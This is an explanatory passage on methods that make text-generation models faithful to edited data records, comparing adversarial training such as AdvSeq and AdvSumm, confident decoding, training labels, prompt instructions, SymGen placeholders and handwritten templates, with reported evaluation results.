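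Even a good extractor can produce more false alarms than real errors. Suppose a tester edits one field in each of 500 records with five fields, then checks every field in the outputs from before and after the edit, for a total of 5,000 comparisons. If the model keeps the old value in 1% of the edited records, there are five retained values to find. An extractor that misreads 1% of the fields will raise about 50 false alarms. Searching for the old value finds the five quickly, but somebody has to find side-effect errors by reading the sentences next to the record. The same is true of additions, because the record lists what the text may state but not everything it should leave out.

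## What makes the output follow the record more closely?

Checking every field of every output takes a lot of work, so researchers have also tried to make the errors rarer. Most of their methods change how the model learns. The safest ones have an ordinary program insert the values.

### Training on disturbed records

After attacking BART, Wu and colleagues proposed a training method called AdvSeq, which shows the model altered inputs while it learns. Each training step has five parts:

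1. BART processes a record and its reference text, with a little random noise in the word vectors, and a backward pass gives the gradient of the loss at each vector.
2. AdvSeq moves the vectors a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. It picks two stretches of the reference that share words with the record. It then replaces those words in the record with similar ones, again in the direction that raises the loss.
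4. BART processes both altered versions, and AdvSeq penalises any difference between the new output probabilities and the original ones.
5. The model's parameters change to reduce the ordinary next-token loss and the penalties together.

The moved vectors in the second part no longer match real words, but they stay so close to the originals that Wu and colleagues consider the meaning unchanged. The third part uses real tokens as replacements, which AdvSeq finds much as Michel and colleagues found harmful words for translation models, except that it considers only the direction of the move and ignores its length.

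The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Wu and colleagues compute it in both directions and add the results, which gives

penalty = Σ (p − q) × log(p / q)

where p is the probability of a word given the original record, q is its probability given the altered one, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The extra passes make training about four times as slow as ordinary fine-tuning and need 1.7 times the memory.

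The results below are for WIKIPERSON biographies written from ordinary, unattacked records.

| Training method | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning of BART | 31.30 | 56.40 |
| Moved vectors only | 31.17 | 56.81 |
| Swapped words only | 29.95 | 56.94 |
| AdvSeq (both) | 30.37 | 57.33 |
| Aug-plan, an earlier method | 17.12 | 56.75 |

AdvSeq raised PARENT by 0.93 points and lowered BLEU by the same amount. The lower BLEU score isn't necessarily a fault, because WIKIPERSON references contain details that the records lack, and a model that leaves out such details will match fewer words in the references.

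Two annotators also compared AdvSeq's text with ordinary BART's for 100 records. They found AdvSeq's more faithful in 40% of cases and less faithful in 19%, with ties in the rest. They found it more informative in 31.5% of cases and less informative in 16%. Their agreement on faithfulness was moderate (Cohen's κ = 0.53).

The annotators' ratings are better evidence of faithfulness than the PARENT scores. Aug-plan, which adds information about entities during training, also beat ordinary BART on PARENT, by less than one point, but the annotators found its texts less faithful in 67.5% of cases and more faithful in only 10.5%.

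AdvSeq is meant to protect against edits, so edited tables are the more important test. Wu and colleagues claim greater robustness on all three of their tasks, but their chart covers only dialogue and summaries. For tables, they show AdvSeq's output for two edited records, those of the musician Adam Darski and the entomologist Achille Raffray.

AdvSeq copied six of the seven new values correctly, including "Damien" and the meaningless occupation "Albright", but changed the seventh, Raffray's new birth month, from "June" to "Jane". Like ordinary BART, it gave Raffray's birthplace as Rio de Janeiro instead of Paris, but it left out the invented studies in Paris and the astronomical society. For Darski's edited record, it made up a debut album from 2006. Two examples are too few to show whether AdvSeq makes fewer errors than BART on attacked tables.

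### Could the model learn to ignore a correction?

AdvSeq trains a model to give the same output when words in the record change. This is correct when only the spelling changes, but when a fact changes, the output should change too.

Suppose the third part of a training step replaces 1931 with 1913 in the record of Anna Keller, the invented chemist, and the model divides its probability between those two years. A model that uses the field gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 before the swap and 0.1 after it, so its penalty for that token is 2 × 0.8 × log 9, or about 3.5. The penalty is zero for a model that gives 1931 a probability of 0.9 both times. AdvSeq would therefore penalize the model that follows the record and favor the one that keeps the old year.

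The ordinary loss has the opposite effect, because the model must still predict 1931 from the original record. It can only do so by reading the field or by memorising the person. If it reads the field, the penalty pushes it to rely slightly less on the exact value. For a new record at test time, the model has no old year to fall back on, so it might produce an inexact value instead of a retained one. "Jane" for "June" would fit this, although one slip proves nothing. If the model has memorised the person, a retained value is more likely.

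How serious this is depends on what the swaps change. Wu and colleagues print two altered records and conclude that the swaps mostly preserve the meaning. In the record of Kevin Wheatley, an Australian soldier, AdvSeq changed his surname to "wheatleys" and his birthplace from "Surry Hills, New South Wales" to "SurRY hills, New South Welsh". In the other record, it changed "Landscape painting" to "Land Painting". The dates stayed the same in both.

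These swaps look more like typing errors than new facts, so the objection is weaker for dates. It still applies to names, because the penalty trains the model to write "Wheatley" when the record has "wheatleys". If an editor had corrected Keller to Kellner, the model could likewise change it back.

One of Wu and colleagues' comparisons also fits the objection. When they used the whole reference instead of two stretches, AdvSeq swapped every record value that the reference mentioned. PARENT fell from 57.33 to 56.59, lower than with moved vectors alone, so swapping more values seems to have removed most of the benefit. But BLEU rose to 31.43, the highest of any version, so a general loss of copying accuracy doesn't obviously explain the lower PARENT score.

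The evidence therefore doesn't answer the objection. A simple, direct test would be to change the birth year in a few thousand records and count how often ordinary BART and AdvSeq each write the new year. The method could also avoid the problem by changing the reference to match whenever a swap alters a value in the record. That might not be enough, since OSU CompLing trained its system on altered records with matching texts, and the system still scored lower on altered records in the GEM task.

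### Disturbing only the vectors

Adversarial training can alter word vectors instead of swapping words, which avoids teaching the model that two particular values are equivalent. Two older methods, FreeAT and FreeLB, move the vectors along the gradient and then minimise the ordinary next-token loss on the altered input. Wu and colleagues tested them only on summaries, where they did little to improve agreement with the article. On XSum, a collection of news articles, ordinary BART scored 45.89 for agreement on QuestEval, compared with 45.90 for FreeLB and 45.16 for FreeAT.

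AdvSeq's version of the same idea scored 47.82 on its own, but 45.90 when Wu and colleagues removed the KL penalty. The penalty accounts for the gain, and it is also the part of AdvSeq that could discourage a model from following a changed value.

AdvSumm, the method with which Gupta and colleagues tried to stop BART from guessing nationalities from names, has no such penalty. It disturbs the vectors that the encoder passes to the decoder:

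new vector = old vector + ε × sign of the gradient

Every entry of a vector moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The encoder and decoder then train together to produce the original reference summary from the disturbed vectors. The gradient determines what to disturb, so nobody has to list names or nationalities.

| Model and training | Wrong nationality | ROUGE-1 |
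|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary | 5.61% | 43.45 |
| BART, with paraphrased articles | 3.96% | 41.91 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76% | 40.02 |
| Flan-T5, ordinary | 0.76% | 39.99 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72% | 37.86 |

AdvSumm cut BART's errors by more than two thirds, a much larger effect than AdvSeq had on WIKIPERSON. It also lowered BART's ROUGE-1 score, a measure of the words shared with the reference, by 3.4 points. Flan-T5 lost 2.1 points for almost no benefit, since it already made few of these errors. The loss also depends on the size of ε. In a separate test on political news, Flan-T5 scored 44.81 without AdvSumm, 41.07 with an ε of 0.01 and only 14.52 with an ε of 0.1.

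The result is encouraging for side-effect errors, because the test changed a name and checked a different fact. It is weaker evidence about the edited field itself, since a low rate of wrong nationalities doesn't show that the new names appeared correctly in the output. The test also used articles, not tables, and Gupta and colleagues left the adaptation to decoder-only models for later work.

### Training the model to leave things out

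Two other methods deal with the noise in the references. Both aim mainly at unsupported additions.

The confidence score of Tian and colleagues is high for a word if the decoder relied on the record or if the word is stock phrasing. In training, it determines which words of the reference the model learns from. The model keeps a word with probability

Cᵖ / (Cᵖ + γ)

where C is the confidence score, and p and γ are numbers that the model adjusts during training. On WikiBio, p settled at about 3.4. With an assumed γ of 0.1 and the invented scores used earlier for Keller, training would keep "born" 89% of the time, "chemist" 83% and "Austrian" 25%. The model would thus see far fewer examples of unsupported nationalities.

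The score also affects which words the model chooses. In some versions, an empty marker replaces any word whose score is below a threshold, and the program deletes the markers at the end. The baseline called Frank Lino a criminal defense attorney, while Tian and colleagues' model stopped after "is an American", which is odd but doesn't give him a false profession. A strict threshold can hurt fluency. With a threshold of 0.8 and a setting that favours longer sentences, raters found 85.4% of the sentences fluent, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of model without confident decoding.

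Filippova labels the training data and leaves the decoder unchanged. She scores each training pair by how much of its reference the record does not support, sorts the scores into five bands, and puts a label for the band in front of the record. The model learns what kind of text goes with each label. When it writes a new biography, it always receives the label for the least unsupported content.

She computed the scores in two ways. The first takes the share of the reference's words that don't occur in the table. The second uses her comparison of a model that is given the table with one that isn't, and counts the words to which the model without the table assigns a higher probability. The methods can disagree about reasonable inferences. One reference described Ozren Nedoklan as "a yugoslav footballer and manager", though his table had no occupation field. Word overlap gave this a high score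 for unsupported content, but the model comparison gave it zero, apparently because the table listed his clubs and his years as a manager.

Filippova had people rate all these approaches on the same 200 WikiBio records. Coverage is the average number of table cells that a sentence expresses.

| System | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Coverage | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encoder-decoder | 51% | 67% | 4.5 | 90% |
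| Confident decoding | 68% | 92% | 4.1 | 95% |
| Labels from word overlap | 76% | 82% | 4.3 | 93% |
| Labels from two models | 66% | 80% | 4.5 | 96% |

All three methods made the text more faithful without making it less fluent. The best method depends on how strictly raters judge inferences. Confident decoding achieved part of its gain by including less information, while the labels from two models kept coverage at the level of the ordinary system. Labeling the data also worked better than deleting the noisy pairs. A model trained only on the cleanest fifth of the pairs had a PARENT precision of 76.3 and a recall of 37.7, compared with 79.5 and 40.9 for one trained on all the pairs with overlap labels.

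None of these records were edited, so the table doesn't measure how often a model keeps an old value after an edit. Confident decoding might help with this, because an old year written from memory should get a low attention score. Tian and colleagues tested whether the method makes a model depend more on its input, by setting the encoder's vectors to zero at random steps. The confident model's outputs changed more often than the ordinary model's. However, more than 65% of the outputs changed even at a noise level of 0.1, and most of the changes were subtle. Briefly hiding the record from a model is also different from changing a value in it. The labels seem less likely to help, since they teach a model to avoid details that the record lacks, not to prefer the record's year over a remembered one.

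### Telling the model to trust the record

For a prompted language model, the easiest remedy is to add an instruction. In their standard prompt, Kochelka and colleagues already told the models to use only the given triples and to keep every value exactly. In a second run, they added a paragraph explaining that some inputs deliberately contradicted common knowledge and telling the models to treat every triple as authoritative, without correcting it, hedging, refusing or adding a disclaimer.

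The average faithfulness rating changed by only −0.012 on the scale from 1 to 5. Nearly half of the texts were identical to those from the first run, and almost 89% got the same score. Gemma 4 E2B gained 0.121 points and Llama 4 Scout lost 0.188, but Kochelka and colleagues attribute the largest changes to formatting in Upper Sorbian. Llama 4 Scout had changed the date of the Battle of White Mountain back to 1620, and an average over 11,388 texts can't show whether the new instruction would have prevented that.

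The experiment measured only what one more warning adds to a standard prompt that was already strict, and most of the models had little room to improve, so it doesn't show that instructions are ineffective. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, a warning about damaged tables helped GPT-5.4 with look-alike characters.

The choice of model mattered more. In English, the large models averaged 4.97 for faithfulness and the small ones 4.70. Kochelka and colleagues also had DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview write texts, which were rated 4.94 for factual records and 4.91 for counterfactual ones. The model classified only 49.3% of the records correctly as factual, counterfactual or fictional, so a model can apparently follow false records well without being good at recognising them.

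### Letting a program insert the values

Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, describe a method called SymGen, in which a language model writes the sentence but not the values. It receives the record and writes placeholders that name the fields. For Keller, the output might be:

{{name}} (born {{birth date}}) was a {{occupation}} from {{birth place}}.

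The model writes text with placeholders, and a program replaces each placeholder with the value in the record. If somebody changes the birth year in the record to 1913, the program inserts 1913 even if the model memorized 1931 during training. In a second version, the model first writes ordinary text and then rewrites it with placeholders.

To test SymGen on false data, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues collected the Wikidata records of 167 famous scientists, such as Albert Einstein and Louis Pasteur. They also made altered copies, replacing the values of half or all of the properties, except name, age and gender, with values picked at random from the other scientists' records. GPT-3.5 wrote obituaries from the records, with and without placeholders, then answered questions such as "Where was X born?" using only the obituaries. The figures are the percentages of answers that exactly matched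 the record.

| Examples in the prompt | All questions: ordinary | All questions: SymGen | Answered questions: ordinary | Answered questions: SymGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1 | 71.8 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| Two | 79.3 | 78.6 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

SymGen had a modest advantage without examples and almost none with two. This is less than one might expect from a method that copies values mechanically, but the test is imprecise. The scores combine real and altered records, so they don't show how often either method gave the true value instead of the altered one. GPT-3.5 answered the test questions, and it may have phrased a correct answer differently or recalled a fact about Einstein. Since a program inserted most of SymGen's values, much of the remaining 16% of mismatches probably came from the test.

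SymGen can still fail, for example when the model chooses the wrong field. In one biography of a fictional philosopher, Helmut Kaiser, GPT-4 put the placeholder for his name where his university should be, so the finished text would say he studied at Helmut Kaiser. Such errors seem to be rare. When three of the researchers checked the placeholders in reports on 20 basketball games, more than 99.5% referred to the right field. Searching the finished text for values that matched the table found the right field for less than half, presumably because many fields in a basketball table contain the same number.

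The model can also write a value out in full instead of using a placeholder. In Kaiser's biography, GPT-4 typed his two awards as plain text, and it could type a remembered date the same way. A tester could catch this by flagging every number or name outside a placeholder. Wrong words between the placeholders are harder to catch. For example, the model's input still includes the name Anna Kovács, so the model could call her Hungarian.

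The placeholders also help people check a text, because a reader can point at a value and see which field it came from. In a study with 60 participants, this cut the time needed to judge a basketball report by about 20% but did not help them find more errors.

### Rules and templates

A handwritten template removes the need for a model. If the sentence above were a template, changing Keller's birth year would change only the year in the output. With a correct template, retained values, side-effect errors and unsupported additions cannot occur. This explains why every fact in the template sentences that Chisholm and colleagues checked matched the record, and why the rule-based RDFpyrealb did only slightly worse on counterfactual records.

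Torroba Hennigen and colleagues note that somebody has to write templates by hand for each subject area, and that the results may sound robotic. A few templates can cover a biography, which had about 19 fields in their tests, but a basketball game had about 644. Filippova points out that a handful of templates would be enough to produce fluent and faithful sentences, and that the hard part is also expressing many fields. Rules that combine more facts tend to produce clumsier text. DCU-NLG-Small uses T5 to rewrite the output of its rules, which improves the grammar but reintroduces the risk that a model will change a fact.

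A template guarantees only that the output matches the record. It repeats a forged date as reliably as a correct one, and it can't repair a damaged table. If the values in Keller's infobox slipped down by one row, the template would produce "(born Anna Keller) was a Graz from 12 March 1931".
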